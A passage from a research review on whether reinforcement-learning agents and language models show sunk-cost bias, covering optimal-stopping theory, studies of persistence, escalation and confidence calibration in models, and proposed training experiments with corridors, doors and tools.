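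A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and refuses to play, so it misses the gain of $0.33. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such an agent never falls short of the unbiased one by more than λ/(1 + λ) times the prize, or $2.50 here. There is no such limit on the losses of a "naive" agent, which expects to behave sensibly in future. If each further step costs λ times what it has already spent, it keeps planning to quit after one more step. With λ at 1/3, its total spending grows by a third with each step and is almost 18 times as large after ten steps.

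We can estimate λ in the corridors by varying the reward for taking the exit. Suppose copies that started two steps from the door take the exit half the time when its reward is 0.8, but copies that first walked six steps do so only when it is 0.95. The walk incurred 0.6 in step penalties and raised the exit reward needed by 0.15, so λ is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. Repeating the test after walks of other lengths would show whether persistence grows in proportion to the penalties incurred. Kleinberg and colleagues consider only λ values of zero or more, but an experimenter should allow for negative ones, since an agent might become more willing to quit after incurring larger penalties.

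A flawed experiment can give a misleading estimate of λ. If we fit λ to the 75% and 90% finishing rates from the start of this section, using the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1 and a step cost of 0.1, we get about 0.55, although λ is zero for every agent in that example.

### When to stop waiting for a better offer

*Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026) extends the idea to optimal stopping, where an agent decides when to accept an offer. A seller receives one random price a day for T days, pays c for each day of waiting, and must sell by the last day. To the seller, selling on day t feels worse than it is by λc(t − 1), or λ times the waiting cost so far.

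The damage depends on what the seller expects of its own bias. Kawase and Nakayoshi call a seller "optimistic" if it expects to be unbiased from tomorrow, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues call naive. Their own "naive" seller expects today's penalty to stay the same, while a sophisticated one knows that the penalty will grow. They work through an example with 12 days, a daily cost of 1, λ at 1 and prices spread evenly between 0 and 8:

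| Seller | Largest possible loss compared with an unbiased seller | Largest possible loss over these 12 days | Expected profit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2 | 55 | 3.12 |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Sophisticated | λc(T − 1) | 11 | 4.76 |

The optimistic seller acts as if waiting one more day would remove the penalty, so the price it demands rises by about 1 a day. From day 6 it demands more than 8, which no buyer will offer, so it has to wait until the last day. The sophisticated seller acts as if waiting cost (1 + λ)c a day, so it sells too early. For the naive seller, the penalty is the same whether it sells today or later, so the penalty cancels out and the seller behaves exactly like an unbiased one.

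We therefore can't infer λ from behaviour in a task like this without an assumption about what the agent expects. The naive seller behaves the same whatever its λ, while the sophisticated seller's bias makes it wait less. If a trainer put the penalty into the reward function, an agent that could observe how much it had spent and learned from the results of its own later choices should come to resemble the sophisticated seller. The corridor test avoids the problem if the agent receives the exit offer only once and finishing carries no penalty, because the agent then has no later decision about quitting to predict.

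## What language-model agents do after long or costly work

Developers often train language models with a length penalty or stop them at a fixed number of tokens, in which case an unfinished answer usually gets no reward. They also limit the number of turns for agents, which here means models that issue commands or searches and read the results.

Under a length penalty, the penalty for tokens a model has already written shouldn't affect its decision to continue. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token loses 0.0005. A model that has written 3,000 tokens has already lost 1.5, more than it can still win, but it should decide the same way as a model that has written 30. Either model should write another 200 tokens if they would raise its chance of being right from 50% to 80%, because the expected gain is 0.3 and the added penalty is 0.1. If they would raise it only to 55%, the model should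 answer now.

Such penalties can change behaviour a great deal. In SeqRoute, a small one sharply cut the use of the expensive model. This shows how an agent spends resources, but not how it values what it has already spent them on. None of the studies of persistence and confidence below compares copies of a model trained with and without a penalty for using tokens, so they can show whether a bias exists but not whether compute costs caused it.

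### A history the model can read

State aliasing is less of a problem for language-model agents. Their software usually adds every command and result to the text they read before the next step, so they can see which path they took.

But a visible history could also bias a language model, even when its weights are fixed. If the model reaches the same situation after 50 commands instead of 5, it receives different text, so it can act differently.

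Some of this difference is justified. An agent can use a record of failed commands to avoid repeating them, and a long record may show that the task is harder than it looked.

The record can also leave out some of the model's work. In one version of the experiments in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), models reasoned step by step before each choice, but later prompts omitted that reasoning. The models could see what they had chosen but not how much reasoning each choice had taken.

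Language models also learn from human writing, which describes people who keep spending on failing projects because of what they have already spent, and contains many warnings against doing so. A model might imitate the mistake or follow the warnings. In either case, we could infer little from its behaviour about how costs in its own training affected it.

### Investing in a failing division

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of an earlier investment. They adapted a classic experiment in which people play a company's financial executive. The executive gives $10 million to one of two divisions, learns how it performed over the next five years, then splits another $20 million between the two. In the original, people gave the most to a failing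 division when they had chosen it themselves.

The model did the reverse. The table shows how much of the $20 million it gave on average to the division that had received the first investment, with 500 trials in each cell:

| Who made the first investment | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

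After a bad result, the model gave slightly less money to the division if it had made the first choice itself. It never gave more than $8 million to a failing division it had chosen.

This is good evidence that this model does not escalate in order to justify an earlier choice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of past costs, because the experiment varied who had made the first investment but not its size, which was $10 million in every condition.

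A second study made the model an adviser to the executive. After a bad result, it never supported a plan to put more money into the failing division, in 500 trials. (The paper's overall figure of 26% support for escalation is hard to interpret, because it also averages in the trials where the executive proposed moving the money.)

The results changed in two other settings. When two model agents discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, but when one decided and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. Past spending can't explain the difference, because the two conditions differed in how the agents shared the decision. The agents' influence on each other during the three rounds of messages seems a more likely cause, although the experiment doesn't show how it works.

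In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million investment.

The prompt also gave the character forward-looking reasons to favour the division, such as the stock options and the risk to the character's reputation. It even described the character as a leader confronting sunk costs. The apparently strong sunk-cost effect therefore shows that a prompt can lead o4-mini to write the decision of a compromised executive, but not that the model itself values a division more after spending more on it.

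### Almost no effect in gpt-oss-120B

A more direct test adds or removes a statement about past investment and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and compared how often it continued a project with and without the statement. Human studies suggest a difference of about 35 percentage points.

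For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions, each with 160 trials, and at most 1.9 points in the other three. Two of those three differences were in the opposite direction to a sunk-cost effect.

The conditions help to rule out the explanation that the models recognized a famous experiment. In half of them, the prompt named the psychological effect under study, and in the other half it described an ordinary task. Bose also used both textbook scenarios and invented ones. Naming the effect made a large difference in other experiments. In one, several scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B went along with them 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never in the ordinary version.

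The model could therefore reproduce a well-known human bias when the prompt named it, but naming the sunk-cost effect didn't produce that effect. A model might also recognise the test and avoid the mistake, since most accounts of the sunk-cost effect call it a fallacy. That explanation is less convincing for the unlabelled, invented scenarios, where the effect was also close to zero.

The test's main weakness is that it made the right answer very clear. The scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A small bias would be hard to detect when one option is so much better. Suppose a model chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1, and past spending adds 0.15 to the apparent value of continuing. If abandoning is really better by 0.5, the bias raises the rate of continuing only from 0.7% to 2.9%. If the options are equally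 good, the same bias raises it from 50% to 82%.

The human figure also comes from other studies with their own scenarios, so the gap between 35 points and almost nothing is only a rough comparison. Bose's result rules out a large sunk-cost effect in this model when the case for quitting is plain. According to Bose, an earlier study of eight models also found weak or negligible effects. We can't infer from either result what a model would do at an exact tie, which is the case that matters for the red and blue doors.

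### Filling a fishing net

Molinaro and colleagues tested persistence in a game where quitting means losing progress. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible, and each net holds 33 units of crab, octopus or fish. Every round brings a new offer of each animal. The player can keep adding the same animal or switch to another, but switching empties the net.

Suppose the net holds 20 units of crab, and the player expects offers of 2 crab or 7 fish each round. Finishing the crab takes seven more rounds, while starting over with fish takes five, so the player should switch. If the net held 25 units of crab, finishing would take four rounds, and the player should continue.

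The researchers measured each player's indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be before the player switches half the time. An optimal player has an indifference point of zero, and a player who persists too long has a positive one. It resembles the distance by which the experimenter moves the red door back in the two-corridor test. The table gives the averages for people and for four models, each of which played 40 times:

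| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, and GPT-5 persisted more. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was so persistent that the researchers couldn't calculate its indifference point. It abandoned its first choice of animal in 10 of 40 games, and only once in each of those 10.

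These figures show persistence beyond the optimum, but not that past effort caused it. A player would also get a positive indifference point if it tended to repeat its last choice or misjudged how long the alternatives take. When Qwen3 32B switched, it chose the best alternative less often than people did, so its persistence may come partly from judging the offers poorly.

The researchers' main experiment suggests that a tendency to repeat choices is a serious alternative explanation. Players chose which of six potions to make and tried to find its recipe, and a failed attempt left nothing in a net to lose. In a version with nonsense words in place of the potions and ingredients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same goal as in the previous trial 94% of the time, although only 17% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web page, repeated its goal 84% of the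 time, compared with 54% for people, and tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked.

Another possibility is that Gemini 2.5 Pro imitated human players. The human data from the fishing game were already public, so Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that the model had trained on them.

A small change to the game could separate the effect of past spending from these other causes. Two copies of a model could each have 20 units of crab in the net and face the same offers, but one would have spent four rounds collecting them and the other eight. If both also needed the same number of rounds to finish, had the same number of rounds remaining, and had equally good reasons to expect future offers, a model that ignores sunk costs should switch equally often in both cases. As it stands, the game measures persistence in the middle of a task, not whether a player later prefers the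 animal that took longer to catch.

### Longer demonstrations for terminal agents

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, lengthened an agent's training examples and describe it going from persisting too little to persisting too much. Of the studies here, theirs comes closest to varying how much long work an agent experiences in training, but the agents learned by imitation, without a reward or a cost for each step.

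The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 59,000 records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing tasks in a computer terminal. Training made Qwen more likely to write what DeepSeek had written at each point. They varied only how much of each record they kept, cutting it off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The 4K model therefore learned from the beginnings of long tasks, while the 16K model also learned from much more of DeepSeek's later work.

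They then gave each model eight attempts at every task in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. They divided the successful attempts into those with no error message in the terminal and those where the agent met an error and still finished:

| Training length | Training time | Successful attempts | Without an error | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10.2 hours | 78 | 17 | 61 |
| 8K | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 | 72 |
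| 12K | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16K | 50.8 hours | 110 | 27 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues call the behaviour "under-persistence" at 4K, "productive persistence" at 12K and "over-persistence" at 16K. They base these labels on the number of successes, error recoveries and run length. They didn't measure the value of stopping, so the labels don't mean that an agent continued when quitting had a higher forward value.

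The number of recoveries rises with training length, but so does the total number of successes. The share of successes that followed an error was 78% at 4K, 74% at 8K and 12K, and 75% at 16K. In a separate hand classification of 36 tasks, the share rose from 39% to 44%. The first method counts any error message, while the second counts only the particular problem that the task was likely to cause. Together, the results give little reason to think that longer examples made recovery a much larger part of success.

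The evidence for over-persistence is also mixed. Successful runs averaged 10.8 turns at 12K and 12.7 at 16K. But the 16K model had more successes on some tasks that need long runs, which would raise the average even if it never continued too long. The average also leaves out failed runs, where pointless persistence should be most common.

Comparing the same task across models removes the first of these problems. The table gives the number of successes out of eight, with the average number of turns per run in brackets:

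| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Crack an archive's password | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Write a web scraper | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Use the Vim text editor | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

The first two tasks support the idea that longer training examples teach models to recover from errors. The Fortran build always fails at first, so every success requires a repair. The 16K model succeeded more often than the 8K model without taking more turns, which suggests that it made better repairs rather than more attempts. Only the models with longer training examples cracked the archive's password, which took them about 30 turns.

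Dang and colleagues use the other two tasks as examples of over-persistence, but the results don't fit that account well. On the web scraper, successes fell from eight at 8K to three at 12K, although the runs were almost exactly the same length. On the Vim task, the 4K model had the longest runs, although it is supposed to persist too little.

Chance could also explain many of these differences. The researchers treat a change of one or two successes out of eight as noise, which includes the fall from five to three on the Vim task. Even a change as large as the rise from three to seven on the Fortran task would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Between 12K and 16K, the model improved on 11 tasks, got worse on 13 and stayed the same on 10.

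The records of failed runs give better evidence that the 16K model sometimes kept working after it should have stopped. On the web scraper, it often produced a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and then kept making corrections, sometimes breaking the program. In one run it repeated the same wrong diagnosis over several turns. This fault may not be a sunk-cost effect, because the agent might be just as likely to keep polishing a finished program that someone else had just written.

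Imitation explains this behaviour more simply. The researchers kept only records of tasks the teacher had completed, so the smaller model probably saw many examples of continuing after a problem and few of giving up. Longer cutoffs would add more examples of continuing.

A second experiment fits this explanation. The researchers took the 8K model and trained it further on selected 16K records, keeping those whose later parts the model already found most predictable. With half of the records, the average run on one server task fell from 14.0 turns to 7.9, and successes rose from four to seven. On another task, the model succeeded every time, as before, but took 9.9 turns instead of 17.5. The maximum length of the examples was the same, so persistence seems to depend on which examples the model learns from and in what order. (The order matters because further training on all the eligible long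 records also raised total successes, from 110 to 123.)

The study therefore gives no direct evidence that agents' valuations depend on their history. To get it, the researchers would have to run the test with copied agents and restored states, using histories that differ in length but contain the same useful information.

### Confidence after longer reasoning

A model's stated confidence in an answer is another kind of valuation. If a model becomes more confident because it used more tokens, rather than because the answer is more likely to be right, it overvalues answers that took longer to produce. Researchers usually check this by measuring calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

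The findings seem to conflict, partly because the studies set the length of reasoning in different ways. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) left the length up to the models. On science questions, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1.

That seems to contradict the idea that models overvalue answers that took more work to reach, but models tend to write more when a question is hard. Suppose easy questions take 2,000 tokens and the model gets 90% of them right, while hard ones take 8,000 and it gets 40% right. Long answers will then have lower accuracy and should come with lower confidence, even if every extra token helped. The bias could still exist among questions of equal difficulty. Zeng and colleagues found a modest rise in calibration error for the smaller models beyond about 10,000 tokens, but question difficulty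 could affect this result too.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by assigning low, medium or high reasoning effort to OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same questions. Accuracy and calibration both improved on average, although they summarize their results as showing that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5%.

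The summary is based partly on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since accuracy on them is zero, calibration error equals average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

But even a perfectly calibrated model could become more confident in its wrong answers after more reasoning. For example, a model might state 70% confidence in every answer after a little reasoning and be right 70% of the time, then state 80% confidence after more reasoning and be right 80% of the time. It is calibrated at both levels, yet its confidence has risen by 10 percentage points on the questions it still gets wrong. Looking only at wrong answers would make this justified increase look like a bias.

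The results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, are harder to dismiss. Across all answers, right and wrong, more reasoning raised accuracy only slightly but raised calibration error considerably more. When a model doesn't know a fact, more reasoning may make a guess seem better supported without adding any evidence. The model would then overvalue the guess after longer work, but not necessarily because of the work's cost.

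In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) also controlled how much Llama-3.1-8B reasoned by changing its instructions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 49 percentage points with no reasoning to 24.5 with the most, contrary to the title's claim that longer reasoning causes overconfidence. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while confidence rose only 3 points from about 95%.

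The study is weak evidence either way. It used 47 trick questions, and only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence level. It also reports a calibration error of 0.015 for the longest reasoning. That figure can't come from the same responses as the 0.245 difference between average confidence and accuracy, because calibration error averages the gaps within groups of responses, and that average can't be smaller than the overall gap.

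### Length or content

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked models' confidence within a single line of reasoning. They recorded models' reasoning on factual questions, cut it off at each tenth of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The question stayed the same, and only the amount of reasoning the model could see changed.

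Models trained to reason at length generally became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while their accuracy changed little. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend in calibration, and sometimes it got worse. If spending tokens made a reasoning model overvalue its answer, its overconfidence should have grown towards the end.

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of one model's reasoning to find out what had helped. They took out the passages where it explored alternatives or went back on an earlier step, and kept those that led directly to its final answer. The table shows the calibration error on two sets of factual questions:

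| Reasoning the model could read | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Only the steps towards the answer | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

The one-sided version was about as badly calibrated as no reasoning, although accuracy hardly changed. It was shorter than the original, so extra tokens can't explain its greater overconfidence. The more likely cause is that the text contained support for the answer and no doubts about it. Adding "Wait" to the end of the model's reasoning to make it continue didn't reliably improve calibration.

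The two studies that asked factual questions may have reached different results because more reasoning helps when the model tests its answer against alternatives but can do harm when the model only elaborates a guess. This explanation is speculative, because the studies also used different models and the questions in SimpleQA are much harder than those in TriviaQA.

Mei and colleagues ran another test that helps separate the effect of having done the work from the effect of reading the text it produced. They gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With a neutral request, calibration error rose slightly on average. When they asked the copy to look for flaws, calibration error fell for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

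Some of the fresh copies were overconfident in the answer even though they had not written the reasoning. A language model's own earlier work and the same text from another source can be nearly identical inputs, and a model that reads an argument for an answer is likely to continue in agreement with it. Self-consistency therefore explains the overconfidence better than effort does. The copies also tended to be more cautious when the researchers hid the first copy's stated confidence level.

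None of these studies can separate the effect of losing reward for tokens from the effect of the tokens' content, because each extra token also gives the model more to read. Separating the two effects requires copies of a model that learn from the same reasoning but lose different amounts of reward for it.

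## Training experiments that would test the prediction

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained agents to reach equal rewards at different costs and then let them choose between those rewards at equal cost. Small agents in a simulated grid would be enough for this experiment, and they are easier to interpret than language models because the experimenter controls everything they observe and how often they visit each door.

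### Training and testing one agent

Each training run produces one agent. In the main version, the agent learns with PPO, observes its exact position and loses 0.1 per step, with γ at 0.99. The run has four stages:

1. The agent practises in the test room with green and yellow doors that give different rewards. Without this practice, its choice between red and blue might show only how the network reacts to an unfamiliar room. The practice continues alongside the corridor training, so that the agent doesn't forget how to choose.
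2. The experimenter places the agent in the long and short corridors in random order, with no way out except the door.
3. Training ends when the agent has opened each door 5,000 times. The experimenter also saves copies of the agent after 100 and 500 openings.
4. With learning and random exploration switched off, the experimenter puts the agent in the test room, one step from both doors, and swaps the doors' sides between trials.

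The saved copies show whether a preference lasts. If it comes from arbitrary starting estimates, it should be strongest after 100 openings and fade by 5,000.

Every run has a paired run with the same random starting weights but the door colours swapped, so any preference for a colour itself cancels out. From here on, "red" means the door at the end of the costlier corridor, whatever its actual colour.

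The experimenter should mix the two corridors during training instead of teaching each in a separate setting. Kacelnik and colleagues describe starlings that met two options in one context, with food after 5 or 10 seconds, and two in another, with food after 10 or 20 seconds. When offered both 10-second options, the birds preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. In a further test, they were indifferent between the two when the preferred option took 14 seconds. If each corridor had its own practice doors, a similar context effect could look like an effect of cost.

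### Measuring the size of a preference

The simplest measure is the share of agents that choose red, but it says little about how much they overvalue it. Suppose every agent overvalues red by 0.047, the bias calculated earlier for a running average of rewards, and random variation between runs also shifts the gap between the two estimates:

| Standard deviation of the gap between runs | Agents choosing red at equal payoffs | Red payoff at which half choose it |
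|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.953 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 0.953 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 0.953 |

The main measure should be the payoff at which the agents become indifferent, because the choice share depends heavily on the noise and that payoff doesn't.

To measure how much agents overvalue or undervalue red, the experimenter has to train separate groups with a reward of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 for red, while the reward for blue is always 1. Changing red's reward only during the test wouldn't work, because learning is off and the agents can't know that the reward has changed. If half the agents in the 0.95 group choose red, they overvalue it by 0.05. Agents that undervalue red will split evenly only when its reward is above 1. Measuring a bias larger than 0.10 would require a wider range of rewards.

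Moving the red door farther away is quicker, since the agent can see the distance and needs no new training. But each step changes the value by 0.1, which is too coarse to measure most of the biases derived so far. Fujimaki and Sakagami used a third method with pigeons. They required one more peck for an option when a bird chose it twice in a row, and one fewer when the bird rejected it twice. This works for animals that keep learning, but in the door test, new learning could erase the preference being measured.

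The gap between the agent's value estimates for the two doors is a useful second measure because it can show a bias too small to change which door it chooses. In PPO, however, such a gap might not affect behaviour.

An agent that ignores costs altogether could also appear to overvalue red. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) faces a similar problem because it measures an agent's motives by raising the cost and seeing how much the agent will accept. It addresses this by repeating the measurement on unrelated behaviours. Here, the experimenter can move one of the practice doors farther away and check whether the agent still walks to it when an equally good door is closer. If it does, its refusal to give up a distant red door is not evidence that it overvalues red.

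### Separating cost from time

In the basic two-corridor test, the long corridor takes more time and also incurs a larger penalty. Four versions of the corridors separate the two:

| Condition | Corridor to red | Corridor to blue |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5 free steps | 5 free steps |
| Time only | 8 free steps | 2 free steps |
| Step penalty | 8 steps at 0.1 | 2 steps at 0.1 |
| Cost at equal time | 4 steps at 0.2, then 1 at 0.1 | 4 steps at 0.05, then 1 at 0.1 |

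The condition in which the corridors do not differ checks the procedure, because any preference there must come from a fault in it. In the equal-time condition, the last step has the same cost in both corridors. Otherwise, the agent could correctly learn that opening the red door itself has a higher cost.

The next table gives the preference each mechanism predicts in the other three conditions. All the predictions are derived, and the last column lists any evidence that the mechanism exists.

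| Mechanism | Time only | Step penalty | Cost at equal time | Evidence for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate value for every position | None | None | None | Theory only |
| Squares in a corridor share an estimate | Blue, slightly | Blue | Blue | Networks can confuse similar states early in training |
| Running average subtracted from rewards, reset each episode | None | Red | Red | Some trainers subtract such averages, usually without the reset |
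| Returns scaled separately for each corridor | Red | Red | None | People and language models make related errors |
| Value carried forward from the previous step | Red | Red, slightly | Blue | The rule fits monkeys' errors |

Three mechanisms would produce a preference for red under a step penalty, so that result alone wouldn't identify the cause. But each row has a different pattern across the three conditions.

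Discounting explains the slight preference for blue in the time-only condition. If all the squares in a corridor share one estimate, it settles at 0.93 for the long corridor and 0.99 for the short one, because the reward is farther away on average in the long corridor. Scaling returns separately gives the equal-time corridors the same estimate, because it removes the difference between large and small penalties and leaves only the number of steps.

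The running average is the only mechanism in the table that matches the starlings' preference, which followed extra work but not extra waiting. This match doesn't show that starlings use such an average. At an update rate of 0.2, the running average should produce a bias of about 0.07 in the equal-time condition, so agents that use it can serve as a check on the experiment. If the test can't detect a preference for red in these agents, failing to find one in ordinary agents would be only weak evidence that they don't have it.

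### Changing what the agent sees and how it learns

The remaining conditions change the budget, the agent's memory, its learning rule or the prizes. These predictions are also derived:

| Condition | Predicted preference | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden within each corridor, no memory | Blue | None from a choice test |
| Position hidden, with memory | Weaker blue or none | PPO agents didn't always use the memory they had |
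| Budget hidden, ordinary rewards | Blue | Hidden time limits distort value estimates |
| Budget hidden, reward for reducing need | Red | None from a choice test |
| Budget visible | None | Agents spend differently when they see their budget |
| Costly routes lead to larger prizes, PPO | Red | PPO agents formed related habits in small mazes |
| Costly routes lead to larger prizes, DQN | Weaker red or none | DQN agents avoided those habits with a large store of experience |

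The budget conditions have no step penalty, but the agent can use any energy left after the door to earn more reward. When the agent can see its budget, the starting energy has to vary in training and be the same at both doors in the test.

For the prize conditions, the agent sees the size of the prize at the entrance and can refuse to go in. If prizes range evenly from 0 to 2, it should accept 60% of offers in the long corridor and 90% in the short one. The experimenter can keep door visits roughly equal by making three offers in the long corridor for every two in the short one. In the test, both prizes are worth 1, and the agent sees neither at the entrance. A control group that has to accept every offer will find the same average prize behind both doors, so it should have no preference.

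The evidence for a difference between PPO and DQN comes from maze experiments by Suau and colleagues. If PPO agents do prefer red, repeating the condition without the usual rescaling of advantages would show whether rescaling contributes to the preference. Suau and colleagues suspect that it causes such habits.

Researchers could build all of this from simple grids like Key2Door, which already has a corridor, a door and a step penalty. Richer environments would show whether a result also holds in more realistic tasks:

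- In the patch-foraging world, long and short routes could lead to identical patches, with the next patch always the same distance away.
- *CRAX* (2026) provides simulated robots for research on safe reinforcement learning. One of its tasks subtracts 0.01 times the square of the robot's action from the reward, which is an action cost, although an experimenter would have to add the routes and doors.
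- *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) adds patchy resources and threats to Craftax, a survival game, to make it more like animal foraging.
- *CheeseBench* (2026) turns nine rodent experiments into text tasks for language models. One is a chamber with two levers, which could require different numbers of presses for the same reward.

### An experiment with a real way to quit

Liu and colleagues point out that standard agents lack a stop action, so an experimenter has to add one to test sunk-cost persistence. During training, an exit could open at a random square and display a random reward, so that the agent learns the value of leaving.

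The test uses the 8-step and 20-step corridors described earlier. In both, the exit stays locked until three steps remain, and continuing is worth about 0.7. The experimenter varies the exit's reward between 0.5 and 0.9 to find the reward at which the agent takes the exit half the time. For an agent that ignores sunk costs, that reward will be the same in both corridors.

The two corridors also differ in how good a deal they were. The 8-step corridor is worth about 0.2 at its entrance and the 20-step one about −1, so the agent would have refused the longer one if it could. This matters because Redish and colleagues found the sunk-cost effect in animals mainly after they had accepted bad offers. A third corridor, with 20 steps and a prize of 3, would separate the two explanations. It is worth about 1 at the entrance, so an agent that persists only after bad deals should behave normally there.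 (The exit's reward has to rise as well, since continuing is worth about 2.7 when three steps remain.)

Past success may also determine whether agents persist. Fujimaki and Sakagami gave pigeons an easy key that required 2 pecks and a high-effort key that the birds normally rejected more than 90% of the time. They offered both keys at the start of a trial, after 20 pecks at the high-effort key's colour, and after a period with an unrelated colour. The birds favoured the high-effort key after pecking its colour only if earlier training had rewarded them for pecking that colour. The evidence is preliminary, since the first of their experiments used only four birds.

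For artificial agents, this suggests training one group in which long walks usually lead to high reward and another in which they don't. The test also needs some offers to follow a delay in an unrelated corridor, to check that any persistence comes from progress in the current corridor and not just from time passing.

A high rate of persistence in language-model agents is weak evidence by itself, so the experimenter has to compare rates of quitting. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that unaided agents with search tools rarely gave an answer even after judging five results from a failing source useless. They might carry on just as long if the earlier searches had been free.

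### The language-model version

A language model can choose between two tools with invented names that do the same calculation equally well. During training, it must complete a set-up task before using either tool, which takes 2,000 tokens for one and 200 for the other. The set-up lengths are assigned at random, and the names are swapped in half the runs. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, the set-up reduces the reward by 1.0 for one tool and 0.1 for the other. In the test, both tools are ready to use. Their names should have the same number of tokens, or calling one will still incur a smaller penalty.

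The longer route also gives the model more to read, but the closest existing experiment suggests a solution to this problem. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. In each pair, one copy earned rewards for a particular sequence of answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 if they started with B.

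After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights, so the copies couldn't read their own histories. Schulz then taught both copies in each of the eight pairs a new task with new answer tokens. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in every pair, by an average of 4.02 points on a scale where 100 points is a reward of 1.

By then, however, the copies had practised different answers. Those with control had produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the others had done so in 634 and had mostly learned to avoid the cost. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote the answers in advance, so that both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same text and received the same number of rewards. The two copies differed only in whether their rewards followed a particular sequence of answers. Again, the copies whose rewards followed the sequence learned a new task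 faster.

Schulz measured how quickly the models learned, not which outcomes they preferred, and the cost worked in the same way for both copies in the first experiment. But the method of fixing the text and changing only the reward would also work for the tools. Both copies could train on the same transcripts in the same order, with different penalties:

| | Penalty for the long-route tool | Penalty for the short-route tool |
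|---|---|---|
| Copy with linked costs | 1.0 every time | 0.1 every time |
| Copy with unlinked costs | 1.0 half the time, 0.1 otherwise | 1.0 half the time, 0.1 otherwise |

If the copies use each tool equally often, they lose the same total reward and read the same text. The prediction is that the copy with linked costs will choose the long-route tool more often than the other copy.

Ordinary training should shift the agent's preference toward the short-route tool or have no effect on it. Suppose each correct result earns 1. In the copy with linked costs, transcripts for the long-route tool then earn 0 and those for the short-route tool earn 0.9. If the trainer subtracts the average of 0.45, the advantages are −0.45 and 0.45, so training makes calls to the long-route tool less likely. If the trainer instead compares answers to the same prompt, and the prompt determines the route, all the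 answers being compared have the same route cost, so it cancels out. Both results are derived from the setup rather than measured.

The model should then choose in at least two contexts. In a fresh context, any preference carried over from training must come from the weights. In the original context, the model can also read the record of both set-up tasks.

A difference between these contexts wouldn't be enough to show an effect of cost, because context alone can change a model's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested five models on choices such as which country to favour, and found that 37% of the pairs of contexts produced significantly different country preferences.

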